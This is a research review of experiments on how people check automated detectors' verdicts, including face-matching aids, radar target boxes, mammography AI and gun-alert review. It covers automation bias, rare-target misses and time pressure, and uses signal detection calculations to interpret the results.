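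A calculation from these averages again suggests that the criterion changed. For the checking group, sensitivity (d′) was about 1.0 with "same" labels and 1.1 with "unresolved" labels, while the criterion (c) fell from about −0.1 to −0.5.

In the third experiment, Fysh and Bindemann built up trust in the labels by removing all wrong ones from the first two-thirds of the test and giving feedback in the first third. In the last third, accuracy was lower with wrong labels than with right ones, by 25 percentage points for pairs showing the same person and 39 points for pairs showing different people. The 39-point figure is imprecise because each student saw only one wrongly labelled pair of different people, for a total of 30 answers.

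Neither study measured how well the same people did without help. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) asked participants to judge 84 pairs of faces on their own and then another 84 with a computer's verdicts. The photographs were in colour and fairly clear. In the first of five experiments, the verdicts were right 97.6% of the time, and the participants knew this. Their accuracy rose from 75% to 83%, though they would have done better by always following the computer.

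Correct verdicts helped most on the pairs people found hardest. Wrong verdicts lowered accuracy by about 5 percentage points on pairs showing the same person and 15 on pairs showing different people. However, only four pairs had wrong verdicts. In the last experiment, one group saw wrong verdicts on pairs that at least 89% of earlier participants had judged correctly without help. Accuracy still fell on these pairs, though by less than on hard ones. A wrong alert can therefore mislead some reviewers even about an image that most people would read correctly.

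### When the picture shows less

The experiments that gave people verdicts on faces did not compare clear photographs with dark or blurred ones. The nearest evidence is *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions* (2022), in which Barragan, Howard and colleagues covered the lower part of one face in each pair with a digital mask. Like darkness or blur, a mask removes information, but it leaves the rest of the face sharp.

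As in the 2020 experiment, the verdicts were random. Without masks, c was 0.21 lower when the verdict was "same" than when it was "different". With masks, the gap grew to 0.45. Volunteers who saw masked faces accepted 13% of false pairs when the verdict was "different" and 33% when it was "same". Their accuracy was lower than without masks, but their average confidence was not, so they may not have noticed how much less they could see.

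A larger gap is what signal detection theory predicts if people give a verdict the same weight in both cases. Someone who wants to be right as often as possible should set the criterion at:

c = ln(odds against a match) / d′

If the odds of a match are R times as high after a "same" verdict as after a "different" one, the gap between the two criteria should be ln(R)/d′, where ln is the natural logarithm. Halving d′ doubles the gap. The average d′ was 1.70 without masks and 0.93 with them, and putting the measured gaps into the formula gives an R of about 1.4 without masks and 1.5 with them. The volunteers may have trusted the algorithm about equally in both conditions, but its verdict had more effect when the faces gave them less information. If so, dark and blurred images should also increase the influence of an alert.

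Verdicts may also change how well people can tell faces apart. With masks, d′ was 1.19 when the verdict was "different" and 0.67 when it was "same". But the margins of error overlapped, and the two values were much closer in a larger follow-up.

In that follow-up, Barragan and colleagues told some volunteers that the algorithm was right 65% of the time and others that it was right 95% of the time. With masked faces, the gaps in c were 0.16 and 0.25 respectively, compared with 0.45 when volunteers had no accuracy figure. Even the second group gave the verdict much less weight than 95% accuracy would justify, since anyone who believed the figure would have followed the algorithm on almost every pair.

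A person who makes the final decision alone can sensibly give weight to an accurate algorithm, but a reviewer who does so provides weaker separate evidence. When pairs of masked faces were labelled "same", volunteers accepted 59% of true pairs and 33% of false ones, so their agreement would multiply the odds of a true match by only 1.8.

### First answers that advice overturned

If people answer before they see the verdict, researchers can count how often it changes their minds. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the specialists judged the same images again with a program's estimate and marks showing the cells it had detected.

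The researchers counted an estimate as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a common method of DNA sequencing. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, a specialist switched to the other side of 25% to agree with the program. These switches corrected a wrong first answer 29 times and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one 38 times.

Rosbach and colleagues report the 38 cases as an automation bias rate of 7% of all assisted estimates. The chance that wrong advice overturns a correct answer must be higher, because that can happen only when the specialist was right at first and the program was wrong. But some of the 38 changes may have had nothing to do with the advice. The specialists did not repeat the task without help, so the study can't show how often they would have changed their minds anyway.

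The program still brought the specialists' estimates closer to the truth on average. When they had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. They gave the program's estimate nearly as much weight as their own, so a specialist who first said 20% and then saw 40% would typically move to close to 30% and cross the cutoff.

*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) separated the verdict from the image more strictly. The photographs disappeared before the 129 participants gave their first answers and did not return when the algorithm's verdict appeared. Seeing the faces differently therefore could not have led participants to change their answers, although they may have reinterpreted what they remembered.

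Participants switched to a correct verdict 1,513 times and gave up a correct answer for a wrong verdict 138 times. The algorithm helped much more often than it harmed because it was right 92.3% of the time, whereas the pathology program made substantial errors on about half of its images. When the verdict was wrong, participants switched to it in 33% of the cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but in only 7% of those where they had been "definitely" sure. Reviewers probably guess more often on poor images, so a wrong verdict would be more likely to change a correct answer.

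### What a correct cue can add

A box also shows the reviewer where to look. The face experiments could not measure this benefit, because participants compared only two faces and did not have to search. Howard and colleagues cite earlier evidence that directing attention to a face helps people tell it from others.

Suppose a crowded frame contains 20 dark objects and the reviewer's d′ for telling a gun from any one of them is 3. If the detector's box marks one object and the reviewer examines only that one, accepting a 1% risk of a false alarm, they will recognise a gun there about 75% of the time. Without the box, the reviewer has to examine all 20. To keep the risk for the whole frame at 1%, they must require much stronger evidence from each object, and will recognise the gun only about 39% of the time. The box therefore nearly doubles the chance of finding the gun, even if it doesn't change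 how any of the objects look.

The calculation assumes that the box marks the gun, but on a false alarm the box directs the reviewer to the object they are most likely to mistake for one. The box also gives the reviewer the object's location, which is a helpful cue, at the same time as the detector's verdict, which is a source of bias.

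## How often do reviewers catch a detector's errors in experiments?

In experiments, people catch some but not all of a detector's errors, and the share varies so much between tasks that no single rate applies to dark or blurred camera images. People who work with an accurate detector usually do better than they would alone, but they can still do worse than if they had accepted all of its answers.

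Reviewers can err by accepting a detector's wrong output (over-reliance) or by rejecting a correct one (under-use). Both errors lower overall accuracy, so that measure alone can't show which occurred.

### Finding a missile launcher in radar images

Some of the tests closest to poor surveillance footage use military radar. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture of the ground from radio echoes, and a vehicle appears in it as a small bright patch. In *Automatic Target Cueing and Operator Performance with Enhanced APG-70 Synthetic Aperture Radar* (See, Davis and Kuperman, 1997), 12 volunteers at a US Air Force base tried to find a Scud missile launcher about ten pixels long in such images. Each image also contained a lorry that resembled the launcher and a smaller van. None of the volunteers had used radar in military operations, though nine had taken part in similar tests.

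Each volunteer searched 180 images with four boxes drawn by detection software, and the same 180 without boxes. In a third of the boxed images, all four boxes were false alarms. In another third, one box marked the launcher and one the lorry, and in the rest a third box marked the van. Volunteers could click anywhere, inside a box or not. This is how often they clicked on the launcher:

| Boxes | Open ground | Beside a line of trees | Among scattered trees | Average |
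|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 80% | 63% | 79% |
| All four false | 100% | 61% | 51% | 71% |
| Launcher and lorry marked | 95% | 91% | 53% | 80% |
| All three vehicles marked | 86% | 96% | 82% | 88% |

See and colleagues concluded that boxes are worse than no boxes when all of them are false, because accuracy was 71% on those images and 79% without boxes. But the 79% is an average over all 180 images, and the paper doesn't report how well people did without boxes on the 60 images where every box was false. If the images the software got wrong were also harder for people, accuracy on them would have been lower with or without boxes. In each type of terrain, average accuracy with boxes was within three percentage points of accuracy without them. The results would therefore look much the same if the boxes had no effect on accuracy.

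The overall confidence ratings allow a fairer comparison, because they cover the same images with and without boxes. Boxes raised average confidence from 4.1 to 4.4 on a six-point scale, while accuracy stayed at 79%. Among scattered trees, boxes raised confidence from 3.1 to 3.8, but accuracy went from 63% to 62%.

Every image contained the launcher, so the volunteers, unlike reviewers of alerts, never had to conclude that there was nothing to find.

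### Other military tests

See and colleagues also review earlier studies, in which the number of false alarms made a large difference. In a 1986 radar study, operators picked the right target 67% of the time without help. This figure was the same with software that produced three false alarms per image, but rose to 90% with one false alarm per image and 93% with none.

In several US Navy tests, people sorted ships in thermal images into seven classes. A program that suggested the right class half the time improved their accuracy in one test, although in a follow-up only programs that were right 70% or 90% of the time made a significant difference. A program that is right half the time provides no information in a yes-or-no task, but it could help here because, if its errors are spread evenly over the other six classes, the class it suggests is six times as likely to be right as any other.

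Another of these tests used thermal images with three levels of distortion and programs that were right 60% or 90% of the time. People were more accurate with a program than without one at every level of distortion, and the more accurate program helped most on the most distorted images. This is encouraging for poor camera images, but overall accuracy doesn't show how often people accepted a wrong name.

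A detector can also give clues it was not designed to give. Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson (2017), in *Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, had 28 soldiers detect and identify simulated people in a virtual environment. The detector highlighted people without identifying them, but it was more likely to highlight one type than another. If a detector highlights 90% of enemy soldiers and 60% of friendly ones, for example, a highlight multiplies the odds that the person is an enemy by 1.5.

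Specialists also respond to how reliable a detector is. Setter, Marciano and colleagues (2007) studied 12 expert analysts of radar images using automatic target marks. When the marks were more reliable, the analysts found more targets but also raised more false alarms. The researchers concluded that reliability changed the analysts' criterion for reporting a target, not their sensitivity. Improving a detector could therefore make reviewers more likely to confirm its remaining false alarms.

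### Measuring how well people use an aid

In *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, Bartlett and McCarley (2017) measured how much of an aid's help people used, which a rise in accuracy alone doesn't show. They calculated how accurate a person and an aid would be together under each of seven rules for combining their answers, then compared these results with the accuracy of real people using an aid.

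Their images consisted of blue and orange dots, with about 52% of the dots in one colour, and people had to say which colour was more common. For the analysis, the researchers treated "orange" as yes and "blue" as no. The aid was right 93% of the time, which corresponds to a sensitivity (d′) of 3, and the participants knew its accuracy. If a person and an aid make unrelated errors, the earlier formula for an ideal combination of two observers becomes:

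d′ together = √(d′ of person² + d′ of aid²)

A person with a d′ of 2.2, about the average here, could reach 3.7 with this aid. The 108 people in the analysis actually reached about 2.7. The table shows how far each rule's prediction was above or below their real performance:

| Rule | What the person does | Predicted d′ minus actual d′ |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence, giving more weight to the better source | +1.00 |
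| Equal weighting | Averages both sets of evidence equally | +0.92 |
| Ideal criterion | Demands less evidence after a "yes" from the aid and more after a "no", by exactly the right amount | +0.69 |
| Either says yes | Answers yes if either the person or the aid would | +0.46 |
| Better one decides | Always follows whichever is more accurate | +0.29 |
| Probability matching | Follows the aid 93% of the time and their own judgement otherwise | +0.11 |
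| Coin flip | Settles every disagreement at random | −0.27 |

People were right about 84% of the time alone and 90% with the aid, but would have reached 93% by always copying its answers. In two of the three experiments, the aid also gave a number for the strength of its evidence, but seeing this number did not make people more accurate. Showing a reviewer the confidence score beside a box may therefore add little.

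People mainly erred by using the aid too little. They shifted their criterion in the right direction after each answer from the aid, but only by about half as much as they should have. Probability matching came closest to predicting their overall performance, but it predicted much larger shifts than they made, so they were probably not using that rule.

Relying too little on the aid is partly a strength when a person's job is to catch its errors. Without the aid, participants said yes to about 14% of the images where the answer was no. With the criterion they used after a "yes" from the aid, a typical participant would confirm roughly 30% of its false alarms. The ideal user, who trusts the aid more, would confirm over half. That level of trust gives the most correct answers overall because a "yes" from this aid is right 93% of the time, but it makes the person a poor check on the aid. If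 most of a detector's alerts are false, the ideal user should trust each one much less.

The aid's errors were also unusually easy to catch because the researchers generated them at random, making them no more common on ambiguous images than on clear ones. A real detector's false alarms tend to be things that resemble the target, so people would probably confirm more of them.

### Why people fall furthest short with the best aids

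Other participants did a similar yes-or-no task with aids that were right 60%, 85% or 96% of the time. The 85% and 96% aids improved their performance, but the 60% aid did not. Even so, participants came close to ideal performance with the 60% aid and fell far short of it with the most reliable ones.

The reason is that ignoring a poor aid costs very little. Take someone who is right 84% of the time alone, which corresponds to a d′ of 2. The formula for optimal weighting gives these results:

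| Aid's accuracy | Best possible accuracy together | Loss from ignoring the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 85% | 1 point |
| 85% | 92% | 8 points |
| 96% | 98% | 14 points |

A person who gives every aid too little weight will therefore perform close to the ideal with the worst aid and far below it with the best, so performing close to the ideal doesn't show that the person has judged the aid correctly.

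People did even worse when they had to search for an object. *Measuring the Efficiency of Automation-Aided Performance in a Simulated Baggage Screening Task* (2021) describes three experiments in which people looked for a knife in colour X-ray images of luggage. The aid was again right 93% of the time. The experiments varied the timing of the aid's answer, how certain people could be about what the target looked like, and how common knives were, but performance was closest to the coin-flip rule in all three.

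The coin-flip rule leads to both errors. Suppose a screener working alone would find 80% of knives and wrongly see a knife in 10% of harmless bags. If the screener settled every disagreement with the aid by flipping a coin, they would reject 10% of the aid's correct alerts and confirm 55% of its false alarms. The experiments don't show that people behaved this way, because other ways of deciding can produce the same overall score. In the dot experiments, for example, the rule that best fit people's overall performance did not match their criteria.

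### Noisy photographs and near-ideal use

People used an aid much better in an experiment with noisy photographs. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 people recruited online to sort 256 images into 16 classes, such as bird, knife and truck. They used phase noise, the same distortion as in Steyvers and colleagues' earlier work, at eight levels from none to severe.

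Each participant worked with one of three image classifiers, which the researchers had trained to be worse than people, about as good, or better. For three-quarters of the images, a panel beside the photograph showed the classifier's top-rated classes in green, with darker shades for those rated more likely. For every image, participants chose a class, rated their confidence as low, medium or high, and then saw the right answer.

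All three classifiers improved people's accuracy, including the one that was less accurate than people working alone. The researchers compared the results with an upper bound that counts an image as correct if either the person or the classifier alone classified it correctly. Nobody could achieve this by design, because it requires knowing who is right, but people came close to it at every noise level.

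Tejeda Lemus and colleagues also report that people did not show automation bias, but their test for it was lenient. The test was whether people performed as if they always chose the classifier's top answer. People clearly outperformed the weakest classifier, but their accuracy was closer to that of the other two. Someone could accept many of a classifier's wrong answers and still pass this test, and the paper doesn't report how often people did this.

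The researchers suggest three reasons for the good results. People are experts at recognising everyday objects, so they know when they are unsure. Rating their confidence may have made them think harder about each answer. They could also learn from the feedback when to trust the classifier. Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because Bartlett and McCarley's participants also received it after every answer.

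The number of possible answers probably matters too. In a yes-or-no task, the answer from an aid that is right 60% of the time is only 1.5 times as likely as the alternative. With 16 classes and evenly spread errors, the same accuracy makes the suggested class about 22 times as likely as any other. A suggestion such as "bicycle" is also easier to check, because the reviewer can look for wheels in the noise, whereas nothing in a cloud of dots shows that "orange" was a mistake.

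Checking a gun alert partly resembles both tasks. A reviewer can look for a trigger or a barrel, as with the bicycle, but must answer yes or no and may never learn whether the answer was right. The experiment therefore shows that people can use an aid well on noisy images, but it doesn't show that people who review gun alerts do so.

### Wrong flags and missed cancers

A 2026 study of breast screening tested how a detector's false alarms and misses each affect the people who use it. The study used ordinary mammograms, not degraded ones, but early cancers can be faint even on a good mammogram.

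Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, asked ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to examine 60 cases while a camera tracked their eyes. At least six weeks later, they examined the same cases again with commercial AI software, which marked any region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The researchers deliberately included many cases the software got wrong. It missed the cancer in 14 cases and marked something in 14 healthy women.

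For the 14 cancers that the software missed, the median share that readers found fell from 71% to 39%, or from about ten cancers to between five and six. Among healthy women whose images the software falsely marked, the share whom readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%.

Even with this improvement, readers wrongly recalled 61% of the healthy women whom the software had marked. Without the software, they had recalled 79% of the same women, so these images also looked suspicious to people.

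The marks may have helped because they came with scores. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a healthy woman whom six of the ten readers wrongly recalled when they worked without the software. The software marked three regions with low scores of 35, 35 and 10, and only two readers recalled her when they saw these scores. The low scores may have reassured readers about something that had already worried them. A gun alert that gives only a box, or a box with a high score, would not reassure a reviewer in this way.

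Taib and colleagues think readers searched less thoroughly when the software did not mark the cancer. Their eyes paused 0.44 times a second in those cases, compared with 0.47 without the software. Over a 30-second reading, this is about 13 pauses instead of 14, which seems too small a difference to explain such a large drop in accuracy. The readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the software had not marked it.

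Part of the change may also have been unrelated to the software's errors. All the readers worked without the software first, and they recalled fewer women in the second round in both groups of cases. A general reluctance to recall women in that round would produce the same pattern. Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, adds that the readers had little experience with AI, so their habits might change with practice.

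Software can also improve a search by guiding where reviewers look. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI support. They spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. This saves effort when the software has marked the cancer, but could make a cancer elsewhere easier to miss.

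The same kind of error can happen within a single image when someone reviews only alerts. If the detector marks an umbrella in a crowded frame, the reviewer may correctly reject it but not notice a gun a few metres away.

### Novices and experts

Experience reduces over-reliance but does not remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale. They thought the suggested ratings came from a new AI system, but the researchers had made them up. The first ten suggestions were all right, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. This is how often the radiologists gave the correct rating:

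| Experience | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, so a test without wrong suggestions would have hidden most of the difference between them. The table doesn't show how accurate they would have been with no suggestion, so some of the gap may come from right suggestions helping rather than wrong ones harming.

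These radiologists followed wrong suggestions far more often than Taib and colleagues' readers followed false marks. One likely reason is that Dratsch and colleagues' system gave definite ratings, and its first ones were all correct, while many of the marks in the later study may have had low scores.

Military training may also make a difference. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy with 702 members of the public in nine countries, all of whom were about the same age and had attended university. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or enemy from the shape of its wings and tail, with some of these features hidden. After answering, they usually received advice from an AI system or a human analyst and could change their answer.

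In the easier rounds, cadets switched to the AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%. These percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials in which it was wrong, the researchers used a statistical model to estimate rates of about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public.

The two groups differed in skill as well as training. In practice rounds with clear images and no time limit, the cadets were right 77% of the time. The public were right 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing between two answers, so they had good reason to follow advice. The gap between the groups remained after the researchers adjusted for practice scores, but the cadets also took the test three years after the public did, when AI was more familiar.

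Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, but this figure is probably misleading as evidence that under-use was much more common than over-reliance. It counts every participant who did not switch after correct advice, and the number of trials suggests that this includes people who had no reason to switch because their first answer was already right.

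General expertise in a subject may not be enough to catch errors. In an experiment, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) asked 1,339 Greek teachers to review a piece of student work that had received 5 out of 10 (*Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, *PNAS Nexus*). The work deserved either 8 or 2, and a list showed which answers were right and wrong. The researchers told some teachers that the mark came from a colleague and others that it came from an AI system.

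When the original mark was too low, the teachers' own marks were on average 1.4 points away from the fair one if they thought a colleague had given the original, and 1.6 points away if they thought AI had. After adjusting for differences between the teachers, the researchers estimated the increase at 22%. When the original mark was too high, the average gap was between 1.8 and 1.9 points, and the supposed source made no clear difference. The experiment involved no images, but it shows that professionals can leave much of an error in place even when the right answer is easy to work out.

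The AI label had the largest effect on teachers who were younger, had more education or felt confident with technology, although the differences between groups were uncertain. Goulas and colleagues think the teachers accepted low marks from AI because they saw it as competent. That explanation is doubtful because the teachers gave their opinions of the AI only after marking the work, and the paper also reports that they rated it as less able than a human colleague.

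### Image quality, detector errors and skill together

None of these experiments varied image quality, the detector's errors and the reviewer's skill together. The Navy ship test and the noisy-photograph experiment by Tejeda Lemus and colleagues varied distortion and the program's accuracy, but neither compared novices with trained reviewers. Dratsch and colleagues compared radiologists with different levels of experience but did not vary mammogram quality. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes a similar test in which researchers altered 30% of an AI system's ratings. That test had only two radiologists at each of three levels of experience.

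The separate results can't be added together, because each factor may change the effect of the others. An expert may catch a detector's error by noticing a detail that a novice would miss. If blur has removed that detail, the expert may do no better than the novice, or may be better at recognising that the image is too poor to judge. Poor images also change the detector's errors, so errors that researchers invent for clear images may not resemble the false alarms that a camera produces at night.

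An experiment that covered all three factors would not have to be very large. Measuring a false-confirmation rate of about 20% to within five percentage points takes roughly 250 independent judgements of false alarms. Three levels of image quality and two levels of skill would need about 1,500 such judgements, plus a similar number for true alerts. For comparison, Tejeda Lemus and colleagues collected more than 30,000 answers. Gathering enough different false alarms from a current detector would be harder than collecting the judgements.

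## What do rare targets, high volume and time pressure do to reviewers?

Reviewers tend to reject more alerts, including true ones, when real targets are rare, and to confirm more, including false ones, when false alarms are rare. Heavy workloads and short viewing times also lead to more mistakes. Most of the evidence comes from simulated baggage searches and fairly clear photographs of faces, so applying it to dark or blurred camera images takes some inference.

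### Why people miss rare targets

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, demonstrated it with a rough imitation of baggage screening, in which people looked for tools in pictures cluttered with other objects. Participants missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

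Fleck and Mitroff, in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected that people often see a rare target just after pressing "no" out of habit. They ran a similar search with 20 people and let half of them correct their previous answer. The table shows the share of tools that people missed:

| Pictures with a tool | Wolfe and colleagues | Fleck and Mitroff, no corrections | Fleck and Mitroff, corrections allowed |
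|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7% | 10% | 4% |
| 10% | – | 19% | 10% |
| 1% or 2% | 30% | 31% | 10% |

Participants who could correct their answers initially missed 27% of the rarest tools, then corrected more than half of those misses. Haste therefore caused many of the misses in this task. In other experiments, however, slowing people down did not help. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe's group tried seven remedies, including making people answer more slowly, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. Those bursts also increased false alarms.

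People may also stop searching too soon or demand more evidence before they say yes. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found signs of both. Observers' criterion and the time they took to say no changed with prevalence, but their sensitivity (d′) did not. Stopping early probably matters less when an alert comes with a box that shows the reviewer where to look, but a stricter criterion matters just as much with or without a box.

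Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found that when targets were rare, the criterion rose by about 1.8 times the typical spread between observers, with no reliable change in sensitivity. The real shift is probably smaller, because the least precise studies reported the largest shifts, which can happen when weak results go unpublished.

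The shift toward rejecting doubtful items as targets became rare was much larger when people were told after every answer whether they were right. This matters for alerts because judging one marked object is more like classifying single items than searching a cluttered picture. Caruso and colleagues cite single-item experiments in which people without feedback shifted the other way, accepting more doubtful items as targets became rare. In one face-matching task, the low-prevalence effect appeared only with feedback.

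Reviewers of gun alerts probably get uneven feedback. If they confirm an alert, the police may later report what the object was, but if they reject one, usually nobody checks. When images are clear, reviewers can see that most alerts are false, which may work like feedback. They may not be able to tell from poor images, so it is harder to predict whether they will become more or less willing to confirm alerts.

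### Professional screeners and camera operators

Training does not remove the effect. *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues, 2013) found that trained screeners miss rare targets too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites similar results for radiologists and for drivers watching for road hazards. In the combined analysis by Caruso and colleagues, professionals changed their criterion for reporting a target about as much as novices did.

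A 2003 study of radiologists, cited by Fleck and Mitroff, found no significant effect of prevalence on accuracy. Radiologists typically spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray and read fewer than 100 images a day, so they have less reason to answer by reflex. Their criterion for reporting disease could still have changed undetected if the study's accuracy measure reflected only how well they told healthy from diseased patients.

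The closest evidence to camera work comes from a simulation in which people watched several surveillance cameras. Carnegie Mellon University's *"Inattentional Blindness," Not Incompetence, Could Explain Many Failures To Detect Threats* reports that they failed to correctly detect about 45% of threats when only two occurred in two hours, and 25% when threats were more frequent. They were watching live video, which is the detector's job in an automated system, whereas a reviewer checks images the detector has already picked out.

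### When nearly every alert is true

The relevant prevalence for a reviewer is the share of alerts that are true, which depends largely on the detector. Queensland's road-camera software, for example, removes 98.7% of assessments before human review. If all of those were of innocent drivers, offences would be 77 times as common in the remaining assessments as in the full set.

People are more likely to report a target when targets are common. In simulated baggage searches where 98% of the bags contained a target, observers raised more false alarms, according to the abstract of Wolfe and Van Wert's paper, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Limits of Visual Inspection* (2010).

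Peltier and Becker (2017), in *Target-present guessing as a function of target prevalence and accumulated information*, also varied how much people could see before answering. Their 39 students looked for a T among 24 letters, most or all of them Ls. In some trials the letters disappeared after the eyes had paused five or ten times. The table shows how often students missed a T and how often they reported one that wasn't there:

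| Displays with a T | Missed, no viewing limit | False alarms, no viewing limit | False alarms, ten pauses | False alarms, five pauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 56% | 0.5% | 3% | 6% |
| 50% | 33% | 6% | 22% | 34% |
| 90% | 18% | 23% | 61% | 68% |

After five pauses, students had looked directly at only about three of the letters, so their answers were mostly guesses based on how common the T was. A reviewer with a dark or blurred frame also has little information and may guess in the same way. Peltier and Becker suggest that prevalence could have more influence when the information is poor, but they did not test this.

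*Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) tested the combined effects of mismatch prevalence and computer advice. In each of three blocks, 78 people judged whether the two faces in each of 40 pairs belonged to the same person. The pairs showed different people 50%, 10% or 5% of the time, depending on the block, and the computer's advice was wrong on three pairs per block. People showed little or no bias in the 50% block but leaned considerably towards "match" in the other two. Each of those two blocks had only one pair of different people that the computer wrongly called a match, so the experiment can't give a reliable false-confirmation rate.

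### How a better detector can weaken the check

A calculation shows how large the effect on reviewers could be. As before, the ideal criterion is the natural logarithm of the odds against a target, divided by d′. Suppose that a reviewer has a d′ of 2 and moves the criterion half as far as the ideal, roughly what Bartlett and McCarley's participants did in response to an aid. The results for three detectors are:

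| Alerts that are true | True alerts confirmed | False alarms confirmed | Multiplier | Confirmed alerts that are true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 6% | 11 | 55% |
| 50% | 84% | 16% | 5.3 | 84% |
| 90% | 94% | 33% | 2.9 | 96% |

Confirmed alerts are still most trustworthy with the best detector, and the reviewer wrongly confirms the fewest (33 per 1,000 alerts, compared with 55 for the worst detector). But the reviewer catches only two-thirds of the best detector's false alarms, compared with 94% of the worst detector's. A company that measured its reviewers on an old detector would overestimate how many of a better one's false alarms they catch.

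Poor images make the shift larger. With a d′ of 1 and the same assumptions, the reviewer would confirm 73% of false alarms when 90% of alerts are true, and reject 73% of real guns when only 10% are true. A better detector's remaining false alarms may also look more like guns, which would lower d′ further.

Experiments have measured the change in criterion in both visual search and face matching, and have shown that close lookalikes make face matching harder. It is an inference from these results that a better gun detector makes its reviewers less effective. To test this directly, researchers would need to give comparable groups of reviewers alerts from a weaker or a stronger detector and count the false alarms each group confirms.

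The overall share of true alerts also doesn't show how rare each type of target is. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The rarest items may also have been harder to see, but a reviewer who often confirms pistols could still be quick to reject an unusual weapon.

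### Frequent false alarms and a growing queue

Operators who receive many false alarms may respond to later alarms slowly or not at all, which engineers call the cry-wolf effect. It is best known from warning systems in places such as cockpits and hospitals, where people have other work and can leave an alarm unanswered. A reviewer who must answer every alert can't ignore one, but can reject it after barely looking at it.

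Fleck and Mitroff's experiment shows what this habit might look like. In the block with the rarest targets, people searched 1,000 pictures, and only 20 contained a tool. Those who couldn't correct their answers responded about a quarter of a second faster on the pictures leading up to a miss than on those leading up to a hit. They also slowed down after a miss, although nobody had told them they were wrong, which suggests they sometimes noticed the mistake.

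High volume also gives reviewers a practical reason to hurry when any waiting alert could show a gun in a school. Suppose alerts arrive at random and a reviewer spends ten seconds on each. With two alerts a minute, an alert waits an average of 2.5 seconds before the reviewer opens it. With five a minute, the average wait is 25 seconds, even though the reviewer is still free a sixth of the time. Spending five seconds on each alert instead would cut that wait to about two seconds.

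### Matching faces against the clock

In *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* (Fysh and Bindemann, 2017), students compared 200 pairs of photographs, 15 or 16 of which showed two different people. A dial showed whether they were keeping to a target average time, which ranged from ten seconds per pair down to two. They could spend longer on a hard pair if they made up the time on others.

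Accuracy fell once the time target dropped to four seconds. Time pressure increased errors by only 5 to 7 percentage points overall, but it mainly affected pairs showing different people. In the second experiment, students correctly rejected only 54% of these pairs at both the four-second and two-second targets.

Longer time targets didn't always make students look for longer. When the target was eight seconds, their correct answers took about three seconds on average. Fysh and Bindemann suggest that the students may have lacked motivation or underestimated the difficulty of the task. Reviewers whose company gives them more time may therefore not use it.

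Time pressure can also make people depend more on a computer. Hua and colleagues showed people pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds, asked for a first answer, and then revealed the computer's answer. People changed their answer in 17.7% of trials after two seconds and 14.8% after ten, partly because their first answers were worse after a short look, so they disagreed more often with a computer that was usually right.

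The computer's verdicts nearly closed the accuracy gap between the two viewing times, bringing accuracy to 78% with two seconds and 80% with ten. When the computer was wrong, accuracy fell by 44% of its starting value with two seconds of viewing and by 31% with ten, but this difference was not statistically significant, and there were only two wrong verdicts for each viewing time. The experiment therefore shows that people rely more on the computer under time pressure, but it doesn't establish that they accept more of its errors.

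### The seconds that reviewers get

The time available for one decision varies widely between jobs:

| Task | Time |
|---|---|
| Checking a gun alert, according to ZeroEyes | can be under 1 second |
| Sending a gun alert to clients and police, according to ZeroEyes | as little as 3 to 5 seconds |
| Inspecting an X-rayed airport bag, cited by Fleck and Mitroff | 3 to 5 seconds on average |
| Matching two faces with no time limit, cited by Hua and colleagues | 5 to 6 seconds on average |
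| Processing a passenger at passport control, cited by Hua and colleagues | target of 40 to 70 seconds |

ZeroEyes's figures are possible review times, not typical ones. They are shorter than the four-second target at which face matching got worse, but the comparison is rough because telling a gun from a phone in a clear picture is easier than telling two similar strangers apart, and people can recognise a familiar object in a fraction of a second.

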